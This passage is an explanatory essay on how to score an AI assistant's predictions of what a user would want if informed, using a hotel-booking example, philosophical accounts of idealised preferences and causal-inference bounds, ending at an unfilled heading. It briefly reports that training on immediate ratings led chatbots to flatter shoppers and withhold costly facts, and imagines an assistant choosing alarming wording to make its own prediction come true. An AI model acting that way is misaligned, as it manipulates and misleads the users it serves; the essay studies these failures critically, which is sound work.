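# Measuring whether a system correctly predicted what someone would want if informed

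## What is being predicted, and why it cannot be looked up

An informed preference is what a person would want if they knew the facts relevant to a choice. AI assistants now book and buy things for people, and they often have to predict informed preferences because people rarely know everything relevant to their requests. These predictions are hard to check because the person usually chooses without the missing fact, so nobody sees what they would have chosen with it. Economists and machine-learning researchers have developed substitutes for this missing observation, but all of them are imperfect.

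Suppose Dana asks an assistant to book the cheaper of two rooms in different hotels, one at $90 a night and the other at $130. Dana does not know that builders work all night next door to the cheaper hotel. The assistant has this information from the guest reviews, and it predicts that she would want the $130 room if she knew. Is that prediction correct?

Assistants already handle bookings much like this one. On August 27, 2026, Google added hotel booking to AI Mode, the conversational side of its search engine. According to Google's *3 new ways to plan and book travel in Search*, users describe their trip and preferences, get a list of hotels with guest reviews and key factors to compare, and then ask AI Mode to help complete the booking. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Mode completes hotel bookings with 10 partners in US rollout*, reported that the feature launched only in the United States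 and only in English, with ten partners. The user still picks the hotel, but something has to determine which factors they see, including whether the builders are mentioned.

### The request, the informed preference and the good

"What Dana wants" could mean what she asked for, which is the $90 room, or what she would choose if someone told her about the builders. More loosely, it could mean what would be good for her.

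What someone would want if informed can easily differ from what seems sensible or what would be good for them. Suppose Dana sleeps with earplugs and is short of money. Told about the noise, she keeps the cheap room. Her informed preference matches her request, so the assistant was wrong to predict that she would want the more expensive room, however sensible that looked. Or suppose she has a six-hour drive the next morning. A night without sleep would be bad for her, perhaps dangerous, but she might know that and still want to save the $40. An assistant that booked the more expensive room because of the drive would be judging her welfare, perhaps correctly, but it would have failed to predict what she would want.

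The distinction goes back to *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020), which separates six things an AI system might follow: a person's instructions, their expressed intentions, their revealed preferences, their informed preferences, their interest or well-being, and moral values. Revealed preferences are the ones a person's behaviour shows. If Dana's last ten bookings were all the cheapest on offer, her revealed preference is for cheap rooms. But those bookings fit a traveller who cares only about price as well as one who cares a great deal about sleep and has so far been lucky enough to have quiet neighbours. The assistant needs to know which kind of traveller Dana is, and her booking record does not show it.

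Gabriel defined informed preferences as what a person would want if they were "rational and informed". The narrower notion used here adds only the facts, and doesn't require Dana to be rational once she has heard about the builders. Gabriel's main worry still applies: someone has to apply a corrective filter to get from observed preferences to informed ones, and the approach is then no longer strictly empirical. Dana's bookings are on file, but someone has to construct the version corrected for what she did not know.

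Gabriel also drew on Hume to distinguish informed preferences from the good, arguing that a fully informed person could still have any goal, including a self-destructive one.

Developers have had to take positions on this. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) covered much the same list and noted that, in practice, efforts to align language models rely heavily on preferences, such as those inferred from people's clicks, although a consensus was emerging that revealed preferences are not enough. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, lists five things for the model to attend to when it helps someone: immediate desires, final goals, "background desiderata" (standards the person holds but might never think to mention), autonomy and wellbeing. The first is roughly Dana's request and the last is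 roughly her good. Her wish for a quiet night would fall under final goals or background desiderata. The list has no separate entry for what she would want if she knew more, but the document applies a similar kind of test elsewhere, when it accepts a user's reliance on the model where the user would endorse that reliance on reflection.

Askell and colleagues also warn against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and tell the model to ask when something is genuinely ambiguous. This is a good warning, because an assistant that is allowed to appeal to what Dana would want if she knew better can justify almost anything, unless someone can show that it was wrong about her.

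### Why waiting does not supply the answer

Most predictions about choices are easy to score because researchers can observe what the person chooses. In the experiment behind *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), people made a series of choices between lotteries and then wrote a prompt describing their preferences to an AI agent, which would act for them in a new series of similar problems. The researchers compared an agent that worked from the past choices with one that worked from the prompt, scoring each by its match rate, meaning how often its choice agreed with the person's own. About half of the subjects conveyed their preferences better through their choices, a quarter did better with the prompt, and for the remaining quarter it made no difference.

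If we try the same with Dana, the assistant keeps quiet and she books the $90 room. That observation is valid, but it shows only what she would choose without knowing about the builders. If a tester used it as the ground truth (the correct answer against which to score a prediction), the assistant would lose a point for predicting the more expensive room, and a rival that had never read the reviews would gain one.

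The tester needs an informed choice, which is the choice a person actually makes after receiving stated facts. If nobody tells Dana the facts, she makes no such choice, and her informed preference is counterfactual, meaning it is what she would have wanted if she had been told.

If the assistant books the cheaper room, Dana will learn about the builders at about one in the morning. But by breakfast she will be judging after hours lying awake, which is not the same as reading a line about noise the day before and weighing it against $40. If the assistant acts on its prediction and books the $130 room, she may never learn about the builders. In that case she sleeps well, finds a bill $40 higher than the one she asked for, and never gives the informed answer that would test the prediction.

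A choice can be uninformed even when the information was within reach. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (Camara, Immorlica and Lucier, 2025) starts from the point that processing information takes effort, so people's choices may not reveal the preferences they would have had after working through everything available to them. If Dana did not read the reviews, her booking is uninformed, even though they were a click away. The paper's example is a firm that wants to forecast demand for a new product that consumers do not yet understand. Consumers get to know the product over time, so the firm can eventually compare its forecast with informed demand. Dana chooses between these two rooms on this night only once, so there is no later, informed choice to compare with a prediction.

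The assistant should probably tell her about a fact this large, but it would still need to make predictions. A hotel has hundreds of facts attached to it, and an assistant that recited them all would be no use to anyone. To single out the builders as worth mentioning, it must already have predicted that they might change her mind. Sometimes, too, nobody will be available to tell. Gabriel points out that when systems work much faster than people, their users may be unable to give them continuous direction, so the systems need to decide well by default.

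Telling her produces an informed choice, which is evidence, but it is her response to one way of being told. The assistant might write that there is construction nearby, that some guests mention noise, or that three people last week could not sleep and asked for their money back. All three could be true. It might tell her before she has seen the prices or after she has decided she wants the cheap room. She probably would not make the same booking in every case.

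*Constructive Alignment* (2026) goes further and argues that interaction constructs preferences as well as revealing them, so the system helps produce the signals it is supposed to optimise for. In the hotel case, an assistant that predicts someone would want the $130 room, and then picks the most alarming of the three sentences, can make its prediction come true.

How much the wording matters depends on the fact. If there is drilling all night, most honest ways of telling Dana would presumably lead to the same answer, and it seems fair to call that answer her informed preference. If the fact is minor, such as a lift that is sometimes slow, the wording could easily decide her answer, and it is less clear that she had a settled preference to predict. All of this assumes agreement on which facts are relevant, which is disputed. There are also formal limits on how far data from other people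 can make up for not having observed her informed answer.

### What can stand in for the missing answer

Since nobody can look up the informed preference, anyone who wants to score the assistant has to use a proxy, meaning something measurable that stands in for it. The main candidates, applied to Dana, are these:

- Tell her about the builders and ask her again, which in an experiment makes the facts she receives an information treatment.
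- Look at which room travellers like her choose when they do know about the noise.
- Ask her after the stay whether she is glad of the room she had, and count a yes as hindsight endorsement.
- Measure her regret, either as felt regret, where she reports wishing she had taken the other room, or as calculated regret, which is the value of the best room on offer minus the value of the room she took.
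- Take the rating she gives when the booking goes through and she has not yet seen the room, which is her immediate approval.
- Have a model write out how the night would go and show that to her, or to another rater, before asking for the rating, a method known as simulated hindsight.

These can give different answers for the same booking. Dana might give five stars on Monday because booking the $90 room was quick and friendly, then regret choosing the place on Wednesday.

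### When the score is also the target

The choice of proxy would matter even if the only aim were to grade assistants. It matters more because of how developers build them.

A language model is a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on examples of questions with good answers. They may then connect it to tools such as a search engine or a booking form, so that it can act as well as reply.

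Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers start with a model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect people's judgements about which of several responses is better, and use these to train a second model, called a reward model, to give any response a single score for how good it is. Finally, they have the first model produce many responses, score them with the reward model, and adjust the first model so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

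RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert describes a newer method alongside it, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which bases the reward on a check of the model's answer. This works well where a checker exists, as for many mathematics problems, but none exists for whether Dana would have wanted the more expensive room. Training on informed preferences therefore has to rely on people's judgements or a model of those judgements.

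Developers also train the system towards whatever they use as the score. Suppose they use immediate approval. One version of the assistant mentions the builders and persuades Dana to spend another $40. Another tells her she has found a bargain in a great location. The second may well leave her happier when she books. If so, training over many thousands of bookings would make the second kind of reply more common, even if nobody at the company intended it.

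Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, found this pattern when they trained chatbots to advise shoppers. As they trained the chatbots on immediate ratings, shoppers' satisfaction rose but the value they got from their purchases fell. They suggest this happened because a rating given before the outcome depends on the rater's forecast of it, which the chatbot can influence. A language model played the shoppers in these training runs, so the results don't establish how large the effect would be in real customers. But the mechanism requires only that people believe some of what the chatbot tells them.

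Lambert calls the general problem over-optimization. The score keeps climbing during training, while the quality that people care about rises, peaks and then declines. The model really does get better at what the score measures, which distinguishes this from memorising training examples, but the score was never quite the right thing to measure. A proxy that errs at random mostly makes a tester's results less precise, but if it errs consistently in one direction and a developer uses it as the reward, the system learns the error. With ratings collected at the moment of booking, the assistant would probably learn to say less about the builders.

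## Which facts, and which version of the person, fix the right answer

A proxy has to stand in for something definite, but "what Dana would want if informed" depends on which facts she is given. Two careful evaluators can therefore grade the same prediction differently. Suppose the assistant predicts that she would want the $130 room. One evaluator tells Dana about the builders, she switches to the $130 room, and the evaluator marks the prediction correct. Another evaluator takes "informed" to mean knowing everything that bears on the choice, and discovers that a delivery of concrete will fail to arrive, so the site will be silent that night. Dana would keep the $90 room if she knew that too, so this evaluator marks the prediction wrong.

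For decades, many philosophers have tried to define what is good for a person as what that person would want with full information. These full-information accounts are theories of well-being, which the assistant doesn't have to predict. But philosophers who propose them have to specify who is informed, about what, and how, and so does anyone who scores the assistant.

### Brandt's test and Railton's adviser

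In 1979, Richard Brandt proposed a test for whether a desire is rational. The person calls the relevant and available facts vividly to mind and reflects on them without anyone pressing a value judgement. Brandt called this process cognitive psychotherapy and counted a desire as rational if it survived the process.

Brandt's process can lead someone to a different choice than simply hearing a fact would. Suppose Dana never pays more than $100 for a room, a rule left over from years when she had very little money. She hears about the builders, applies the rule and books the $90 room. If she spent an afternoon picturing the drilling and her now comfortable bank balance, she might drop the rule. An assistant that predicted the $90 room would then be right about what she chose after hearing the fact, but wrong about what she would choose after Brandt's process.

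Brandt counted only available facts, which would exclude the failed delivery if nobody could yet have known about it. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, an outline of the debate over these theories, mentions Don Loeb's objection that if only the science of the day counts, a person's good depends implausibly on the state of science. This objection is awkward for a theory of well-being but matters much less for a scoring rule, since an assistant should hardly lose marks for missing what nobody could have known.

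Piper's objection in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* is more troublesome here. Brandt's test is retrospective because a person applies it to desires they already have. Dana may never have had a view about drilling at night. News of the builders could give her a new desire to be somewhere else, and sorting through her existing desires would not reveal it.

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, made the informed person an adviser. This adviser, A+, is an actual person, A, given complete and vivid knowledge of A's body, mind, history and surroundings, and faultless reasoning about how to reach A's ends. What is good for A depends on what A+ would want A to want if A+ were about to step into A's position. Railton used this rather than what A+ wants for himself because the two can differ. For example, A+ has no use for more information, since he has it all, but he may well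 want A to find out more.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated but doesn't know it. Milk would make him worse, while clear liquids would soon help. Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who knows this and how unappealing Lonnie would find the liquids, would still want him to want them.

Suppose a doctor explains all this to the real Lonnie. Railton accepted that learning such things may not remove a desire, so Lonnie might drink the milk while wishing he didn't want it. An assistant that predicted "milk" would be right about his informed choice but wrong about what Lonnie-Plus would advise. The advice matters to Railton because he is writing about what is good for Lonnie. An evaluator of informed preferences has to decide whether to score the assistant against what Lonnie would pick or what he would want himself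 to pick.

Idealisation can also change much more than what the person knows. *On the limits of idealized values* mentions intelligence, will-power, dispassion, empathy and coherence among the things a theorist might add to the imagined self. Dana might stick to her budget if she had more will-power, and she might not mind the noise if she were more dispassionate. Someone asking only what Dana would want if she knew about the builders has to leave such improvements out.

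### What one mind can know, and for whom it speaks

Railton's adviser has to know what each option would be like, and Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that this makes the approach unworkable. An adviser comparing life in a monastery with life in the army could learn about both from descriptions, but no description can fully convey some experiences. The alternative is to live both lives, and Sobel considered two ways of doing that.

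In the serial version, the adviser lives one life after another and remembers them all, so the earlier lives affect how the adviser experiences the later ones. Sobel (2009) recalled his example of first kisses in *Subjectivism and Idealization*: someone who has already had many cannot experience another as a person who had never kissed anyone would. In the amnesia version, the adviser forgets each life before starting the next, so every first kiss is experienced as a first. But the verdicts then come from within very different lives. The monk and the soldier may disagree about which life was better, and it isn't obvious whose judgement should prevail.

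Gwern argues in reply that Sobel's case depends on the adviser never making a mistake, and that almost any moral theory would fail by that standard. *Against utilitarianism* also describes a proposal to compare lives two at a time and award points, which should rank them accurately, if not with perfect precision. A commenter on the outline suggested that some lives may have no ranking, much as some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not.

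Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, questioned whether living a life leads someone to judge it correctly. In the discussion of *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a post about that proposal, he said that a version of himself addicted to heroin would think heroin a great idea, and that he did not want this to count as a reason to give him any. He was also willing to let a kind of parliament of possible selves settle their disagreements. Another commenter objected that nobody accepts a vote as the final way to compare the well-being of different people, so it is unclear why it should work within one person.

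The heroin case leads to Connie Rosati's 1995 worry that the informed person may no longer speak for the original one. Absorbing so much information would change anybody. The informed adviser might be wiser, but the original person could reasonably ask why this stranger's wishes should count as their own. Sobel described an extreme version of the problem in 1994, in which an adviser who had known near-perfect lives might conclude from the actual person's prospects that they would be better off dead.

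Defenders answer that people often welcome the changes that information brings. Sobel observed in 2009 that visitors ask locals which restaurants are good, and that it would be odd to refuse the answer because the desires it produced might feel alien. That seems right for restaurants but is less convincing for an adviser who has lived a thousand lives, because the adviser has so much more information. Dana is still Dana after reading one sentence about construction, but if she knew everything, she would also know what the cleaners earn in both hotels and how the trip will turn out, and she might want to stay at home.

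### Why correct the preference at all

David Enoch asked a more basic question in 2005. If a person's desires determine what is good for them, why correct the desires first? He compared desires to a watch, in a passage Sobel quotes at length. People keep a watch's battery charged because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a working watch tracks it better. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right and there would be nothing to fix. Enoch thought philosophers had started from people's actual desires, found that these gave bad answers, and patched the theory until the answers improved.

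An evaluator who already believes that Dana should take the quieter room can also easily keep adding facts, or time to reflect, until the imagined Dana agrees.

Sobel replied that a desire based on a mistake is not really for the option as it is. When Dana asked for the $90 room, she was picturing a quiet one, but no quiet room was available at that price. Correcting her belief makes her preference about the actual room, and nobody has to decide first which room she ought to want. Sobel compared this to a careful test of someone's favourite ice cream. The taster cleanses the palate between flavours, is about equally hungry for each, and tries them in varied orders. The designer can justify each step without knowing which flavour will win. Enoch was not satisfied and responded in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

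Whoever is right about well-being, the ice-cream test is a good model for an evaluator, who should be able to defend each correction before knowing what answer it produces. Sobel's reply also suggests including only facts that change what the option would be like. The builders clearly qualify. But suppose the cheaper hotel belongs to a company that Dana boycotts. This wouldn't affect her sleep, yet she would surely want to know. A wider rule would include any fact that might change her mind, but that would also include the news that a guest died in the room in 1974. Some people would move hotels over that and later feel silly. No general rule seems to sort these cases, so the evaluator has to list the facts.

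### Facts that come only with the experience

Some relevant information can't be put on a list of facts, because people can learn it only through experience. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative when it teaches people something they could not have learned without it and also changes what they care about. Having a first child is a standard example. People don't know beforehand what being a parent would be like for them. Once they know, they judge with a parent's preferences, so they never have the information and their original preferences at the same time.

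This problem is harder to avoid than Sobel's puzzle, because it arises in ordinary decisions and doesn't need an adviser with a thousand lives. A better predictor wouldn't remove it either. In *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, Villiger (2026) assumed for the sake of argument that an AI system draws correct conclusions whenever the relevant data exist. He still concluded that it could not make a transformative choice rational, because it cannot fill the gap in what the person can know. Asking the parent later doesn't fill that gap either. Elizabeth Harman has argued that people can reasonably be glad of a choice that was not the right one.

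An evaluator could still ask what someone would choose after reading twenty honest accounts by parents, and an assistant could predict the answer well or badly. But that choice may differ from what the person would want if they knew what parenthood was like, so the evaluator shouldn't report one as the other. Choosing a hotel room raises little of this difficulty, because most adults have been kept awake by noise and one more bad night is unlikely to change what they value.

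### Preferences that form when someone asks

All of this assumes that Dana has a preference that the facts would reveal. *Constructive Alignment* argues that interaction constructs preferences, citing decades of decision research. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, even though the two are equivalent. They also express different preferences depending on whether researchers ask them to choose between options, rate each one or put a price on it, and hunger changes how patient they are.

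Railton had noticed a milder form of the problem. He wrote that giving people enough information to reveal their interests may disturb what one is trying to observe. He thought this called for caution and a "perturbation theory", an account of how the measurement changes the result, but was not a sufficient reason for scepticism. A cold thermometer slightly cools the water it measures, but the water already had a temperature. If preferences are constructed, however, there may sometimes have been no preference to measure.

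The evidence allows different conclusions for different choices. The studies reviewed in *Constructive Alignment* found that making a choice changes later preferences mostly when the initial ones were weak or uncertain. Wording probably matters most in those cases too. Villiger also discusses hard choices, in which the best options are "on a par" and a person creates a new reason by committing to one of them. In that case, there would be no informed preference for an assistant to find before the person commits.

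An evaluator can allow for this by preparing several accurate wordings. If the answer would be the same under all of them, the evaluator can reasonably treat it as the fact to predict. If the answer would change with the wording, the right entry is "no settled preference", and an assistant that confidently named either room was overconfident. Checking this takes experiments that give people the facts, usually with many participants, because Dana can hear the news for the first time only once.

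The assistant under test should not choose the wording. Villiger, drawing on work by Sharadin, notes that a film recommender can become more accurate by changing its users. It keeps suggesting a type of film they only moderately enjoy, and watching more of it makes them like it more. The predictions improve, although the system has learned nothing new about what its users originally wanted.

### Correcting one mistake

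The objections to full information are strong, but most of them are weaker when only one belief changes. Railton observed that people seem to think there are fairly definite answers about how someone's desires would change if their beliefs changed in limited ways. For example, if Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, he would no longer want to act on the craving. Railton hoped to reach A+ through a series of such limited changes, but he admitted that this works only if their order doesn't affect the final result, which he called a big "if". Someone who corrects a single belief doesn't need that assumption.

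The clearest cases are those where the person is mistaken only about how to get something they already want. In Bernard Williams's example, a man wants a gin and tonic and thinks the bottle in front of him contains gin, when it contains petrol. We don't need a theory of ideal advisers to predict what he would want if he knew, because he would still want a gin and tonic and would realize he can't make one from that bottle.

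Dana's case is close to this if she just wants a decent night's sleep at a reasonable price. But it is less clear-cut, because the fact also makes her weigh sleep against $40, which she may never have done before. A long list of facts would make the problem worse, since she might react differently to the noise if she had just read about the free breakfast. So the evaluator has good reason to keep the list short and, when there are several facts, to vary their order.

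### The target, written down

For the hotel booking, an evaluator could fix the target before scoring any predictions:

| What to settle | Entry for Dana's booking |
|---|---|
| Which facts | Builders work all night next door to the $90 hotel on the date of her stay. Guest reviews contained this when she made the request. She also sees both prices and the original listings, but nothing that came to light later. |
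| How she learns them | She reads one of three plain sentences, which someone unconnected with the assistant has written and checked for accuracy. The two rooms appear in random order, with no recommendation. |
| How long she reflects | Up to ten minutes, without searching for anything else. |
| Who answers | Dana herself, on the day of the request, with her own budget, habits and dislikes. She is no wiser or more disciplined than usual, and she has not yet slept in either room. |
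| What counts as the answer | The room she would book with her own money. If the choice would depend on which sentence she read, the entry is "no settled preference". |

Another evaluator could defend different entries. Ten minutes suits a hotel booking but would be far too short for a decision about surgery. Letting Dana search further would make the test more like real booking, but the evaluator would no longer know which facts she had. Someone interested in her welfare might reasonably prefer the answer she would give the morning after.

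With these entries, the failed concrete delivery doesn't count against the assistant, and Dana's rule about never paying more than $100 isn't an error to correct. If she would keep the $90 room because of that rule, then that room is the correct prediction, even if the assistant books without telling her and nobody ever sees her answer.

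## What data can show about a choice that was never made

Once an evaluator has written down the target, Dana has two potential choices. C0 is the room she would book without knowing about the builders, and C1 is the room she would book after reading a plain sentence about them. The assistant has to predict C1, but the evaluator sees only the room she books, which is C1 if somebody has told her about the builders and C0 otherwise.

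A child who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme cannot spend that same year on the standard one, so nobody can observe the new programme's effect on that child. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. He described two ways around it, both of which rest on untestable assumptions.

One approach is to assume that some things stay the same. Someone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on concludes that the switch did it, assuming that the room would otherwise have stayed dark and that its earlier darkness does not affect what the switch does now. Holland called these assumptions temporal stability and causal transience. An evaluator who takes Dana's request as C0, tells her about the builders and records her booking as C1 makes both assumptions. The first fails if Dana would have changed her mind anyway, and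 the second fails if she is reluctant to go back on a request she has just made. Another approach is to find two travellers who are alike and tell only one of them about the builders. Laboratory scientists do this with carefully prepared samples, but it is hard to believe that two people choosing hotels are similar enough.

The second way is to estimate the average effect across a group instead of the effect on one person. The evaluator tells the news to a random half of a large group and compares the two halves' bookings. This gives a good estimate of how the news changes the share of people who book each room. But Holland warned that if the effect varies a lot between people, even a careful estimate of the average may be irrelevant to a particular person.

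### A correct forecast for the group

Suppose an evaluator tells 100 travellers about the builders, and 70 of them choose the $130 room over the $90 one. For a similar group of 100 who haven't been told, the assistant predicts that 70 would choose the $130 room if they knew. Even if that total is exactly right, anywhere from 40 to 100 of the individual predictions could be correct, because the 70 travellers the assistant picked may not be the 70 who would choose that room.

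If an assistant predicts A for 30 of 100 people and B for the other 70, and 30 of the 100 would choose A and 70 would choose B, all 30 predictions of A could still be wrong. This happens if they all go to people who would choose B. The 70 predictions of B then go to the other 40 people who would choose B and the 30 who would choose A, so 40 predictions are right and 60 are wrong. At least 40 must be right, because the 70 people with a prediction of B and the 70 who would choose B add up to 140, and with only 100 people, at least 40 must be in both groups.

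The individual accuracy is therefore anywhere from 40% to 100%. This range follows from the Fréchet inequalities, under which the overlap between two groups is at least the sum of their shares minus one, and at most the smaller share. *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (2024) applies these inequalities to the effects of treatments on individuals.

Suppose 70 of 100 people would want B if informed. An assistant that predicted B for 70 of them at random would be right about 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). One that predicted B for everyone would be right 70% of the time, even though its forecast for the group, 100%, would be badly wrong. So an assistant can forecast the group perfectly and still predict individuals less accurately than one that doesn't try to tell them apart.

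A predictor can closely match the average difference between two groups without predicting how individuals within each group differ. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, tested "digital twins", language models that receive a person's answers to hundreds of questions and then predict how that person would answer new ones. They compared people with their twins on 12 experiments, each with two conditions. In the framing experiment, the difference between conditions was fairly similar for the people (0.761 standard deviations) and the twins (0.941). But within each condition, the correlation between a person's answer and their own twin's answer was 0.003, so shuffling the twins' answers among the people in that condition would have predicted individual answers about as well.

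The median correlation across the experiments was 0.028. The highest, 0.260, came from an experiment in which the twins got the direction of the average effect wrong, so twins can have some success predicting individuals even when they get the group result wrong. The twins in these 12 experiments ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small and now old model. Wang and colleagues also tried newer models on a study of political attitudes. The newer models improved some measures but did not reliably reduce the number of people researchers would need to ask.

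Accuracy figures need a baseline for the same reason. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared people's answers with those of their digital twins, language models given information about each person, on 164 outcomes across 19 new studies. Accuracy was one minus the average error, measured as a fraction of the answer scale. The twins scored 0.748, the same language model with no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The correlation between the twins' answers and people's answers averaged about 0.20. An assistant with 75% accuracy on informed choices might likewise know almost nothing specific to Dana.

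### How many people changed their minds

An evaluator faces a similar gap when estimating how many people a fact would sway. If the fact would change hardly anyone's mind, the assistant can usually go by the request, but if it would change nearly everyone's, the request is a poor guide.

Take a fact that could push people either way. The cheaper hotel has a live band in its bar until midnight. Some travellers would go there for the music and others would flee. Suppose 40% of travellers choose A when they don't know about the band and 52% choose A when they do. The share has moved by 12 percentage points, but the number of people who switched could be very different:

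| Out of 100 travellers | Fewest switches | Most switches |
|---|---|---|
| Choose A either way | 40 | 0 |
| Switch from A to B | 0 | 40 |
| Switch from B to A | 12 | 52 |
| Choose B either way | 48 | 8 |
| **Total who switch** | **12** | **92** |

In both columns, 40 people choose A without the news and 52 choose A with it. At least 12 people must switch to produce this change. At most 92 switch, if all 40 who would have chosen A switch to B and 52 of the 60 who would have chosen B switch to A. The other 8 must stay with B, because only 52 people choose A with the news.

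Collecting more data of the same kind would not narrow this range, which would run from 12% to 92% even if the two percentages were exact. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) points out that random assignment doesn't help either, because it provides no information about how the two potential outcomes are related in the same person. The paper adds that only extreme cases reach the ends of such a range. The two percentages allow for a case in which every traveller who had picked the cheap room would avoid the band. That would be strange, but ruling it out takes some knowledge of travellers and music.

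In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) studied this problem for companies that test changes to their websites. If half of users click with the old version and half click with the new one, the change may have affected nobody, or it may have made half the users start clicking and the other half stop. He derived the tightest possible bounds on the share of people who are worse off, and showed that knowing more about each person narrows these bounds.

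The same approach works for the band. Suppose half of the travellers are under 35, and the news raises the share of them choosing A from 40% to 90%. Among the older half, the share falls from 40% to 14%. The overall share still rises from 40% to 52%. Between 50% and 70% of the younger travellers must have switched, and between 26% and 54% of the older ones. Averaging the two gives a range of 38% to 62% for everyone, compared with 12% to 92% without the age split, which rules out the possibility that hardly anybody cares about the band.

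More details about the travellers could narrow the range further. It shrinks to a single value only if, among people with the same recorded details, everyone makes the same choice in at least one of the two conditions. For example, if no traveller of a certain kind would book the cheap room without the news, everyone of that kind who books it with the news has switched. Kallus regards such cases as degenerate, and they are probably rare among hotel guests.

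### Telling some travellers at random

Fortunately, an evaluator can measure the assistant's accuracy without ever seeing both choices by the same person. The assistant predicts C1, so the evaluator needs C1 from a fair sample of the people it made predictions about. The test could go as follows:

1. For each of 2,000 travellers who have asked for room A, the assistant records which room it thinks they would book if they knew about the builders. These are frozen predictions: the evaluator stores them before anyone hears the news, so the assistant can't adjust them or use them to influence the answers.
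2. The evaluator draws 1,000 of the travellers at random and shows each of them one of the three plain sentences. The others see the ordinary listings.
3. Everyone books a room.
4. The evaluator compares the bookings of the informed travellers with the predictions for those same people.

If 780 of the 1,000 predictions match, the estimated accuracy is 78%, with a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points. Because the draw was random, this estimate applies to all 2,000 travellers, including those who never heard about the builders.

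Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2023), in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, worked out when a calculation of this kind is valid. They were writing about medicine, where a doctor may want to know a patient's risk without a drug that many similar patients take. Their result doesn't require the prediction model to be a good one, which is just as well, since the purpose of the test is to find out whether it is. It does require three conditions:

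- Consistency: what the informed travellers do is what they would do under the treatment as the evaluator defined it. This could fail if a helpful receptionist gave some of them a fourth version of the news, or if people chose differently because they knew they were in a study.
- Exchangeability: the informed and uninformed travellers are alike, at least once the evaluator has allowed for recorded differences between them.
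- Positivity: every kind of traveller has some chance of receiving the news.

Choosing at random whom to tell takes care of the last two. People needn't all have the same chance of being told. If the evaluator gives each business traveller a one-in-four chance of hearing the news, each one who hears it counts four times in the average.

Without a random draw, scoring the assistant only on travellers who had found out about the builders for themselves is likely to give a biased result. People who read reviews closely enough to learn about noise probably mind it more than most, so an assistant that predicted B for everyone would score higher on them than on travellers in general. Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, examined the medical version of this method, which scores predictions about a treatment only on patients who happened to follow it, and found it prone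 to selection bias. Weighting can correct this, but only if the researchers have recorded everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, and a hotel site is unlikely to have records of which travellers sleep badly.

The overall figure of 78% also needs a baseline. If 680 of the 1,000 informed travellers stick with room A, an assistant that simply repeated the request would score 68%. The evaluator can look separately at the travellers for whom the assistant predicted a change of mind. Suppose 150 of 200 such travellers in the informed half booked room B, compared with 10 of 200 in the uninformed half. The assistant was then right about 75% of the informed travellers it expected to change their minds, and the news accounts for about 70 of those 75 percentage points. The evaluator can split the travellers this way because the request and the prediction were both recorded before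 the draw.

Even so, the test doesn't show which of the 150 would have kept room A without the news. Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, distinguish two kinds of question. A hockey player can ask what would happen if they shot instead of passing, and can learn the answer by trying both in similar situations. A player who passed and failed to score can also ask what would have happened on that occasion if they had shot. This second question takes the known result into account, and answering it requires a causal model of how that result came about. "Would travellers like Dana book room B if told?" is the first kind of question. "Dana took room A, slept badly and complained, so would she have booked room B if told?" is the second kind, and informing travellers at random is not enough to answer it.

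The 78% also applies only to this information treatment. Some travellers may have skimmed the sentence or disbelieved it, and the assistant could score well partly by predicting who skims. The test cannot measure how well the assistant predicts what travellers would want if they fully understood the noise.

### When the assistant acts on its prediction

The random draw matters more once the assistant starts acting on its predictions. If it books room B for everyone it expects to want B, without mentioning the builders, the company's records will show how those travellers liked room B, but not how they would have slept in room A.

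Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, because earlier decisions determine which cases receive a label, or recorded outcome. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail as an example. Courts want to predict what defendants would do if released, but they can observe this only for the defendants whom judges released. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) adds that a judge may act on something that never enters the records, so released and detained defendants may differ even when their records look identical. The same problem arises when a traveller overrules the assistant because a friend has warned her about the street.

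Collecting more of these records can make a predictor worse. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove this in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* with a small example, restated here as a story about loans. Nine-tenths of applicants belong to a first type and one-tenth to a second, and all of them would repay. The lender's model starts out favouring the second type, so only they get loans, and they all repay. When the lender retrains the model on these loans, it learns to favour the second type as strongly as its settings allow. With data on everyone, it would have learned to treat the two types alike. These two results are as far apart as any two models in the example can be.

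An assistant could go wrong in the same way. If it books room B for everyone who has ever complained about noise, and they all give good ratings, it will seem to have found a reliable rule, even if half of them would rather have had the $40. Valdrighi and colleagues propose training on the worst plausible values of the missing outcomes. This keeps the model within a known distance of the right one, and the distance shrinks as more outcomes are observed. Hotel bookings allow a simpler remedy. On a small random share of them, the assistant can tell the traveller about the builders and let them choose, which takes the traveller a few seconds.

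### Judging a decision-maker by results

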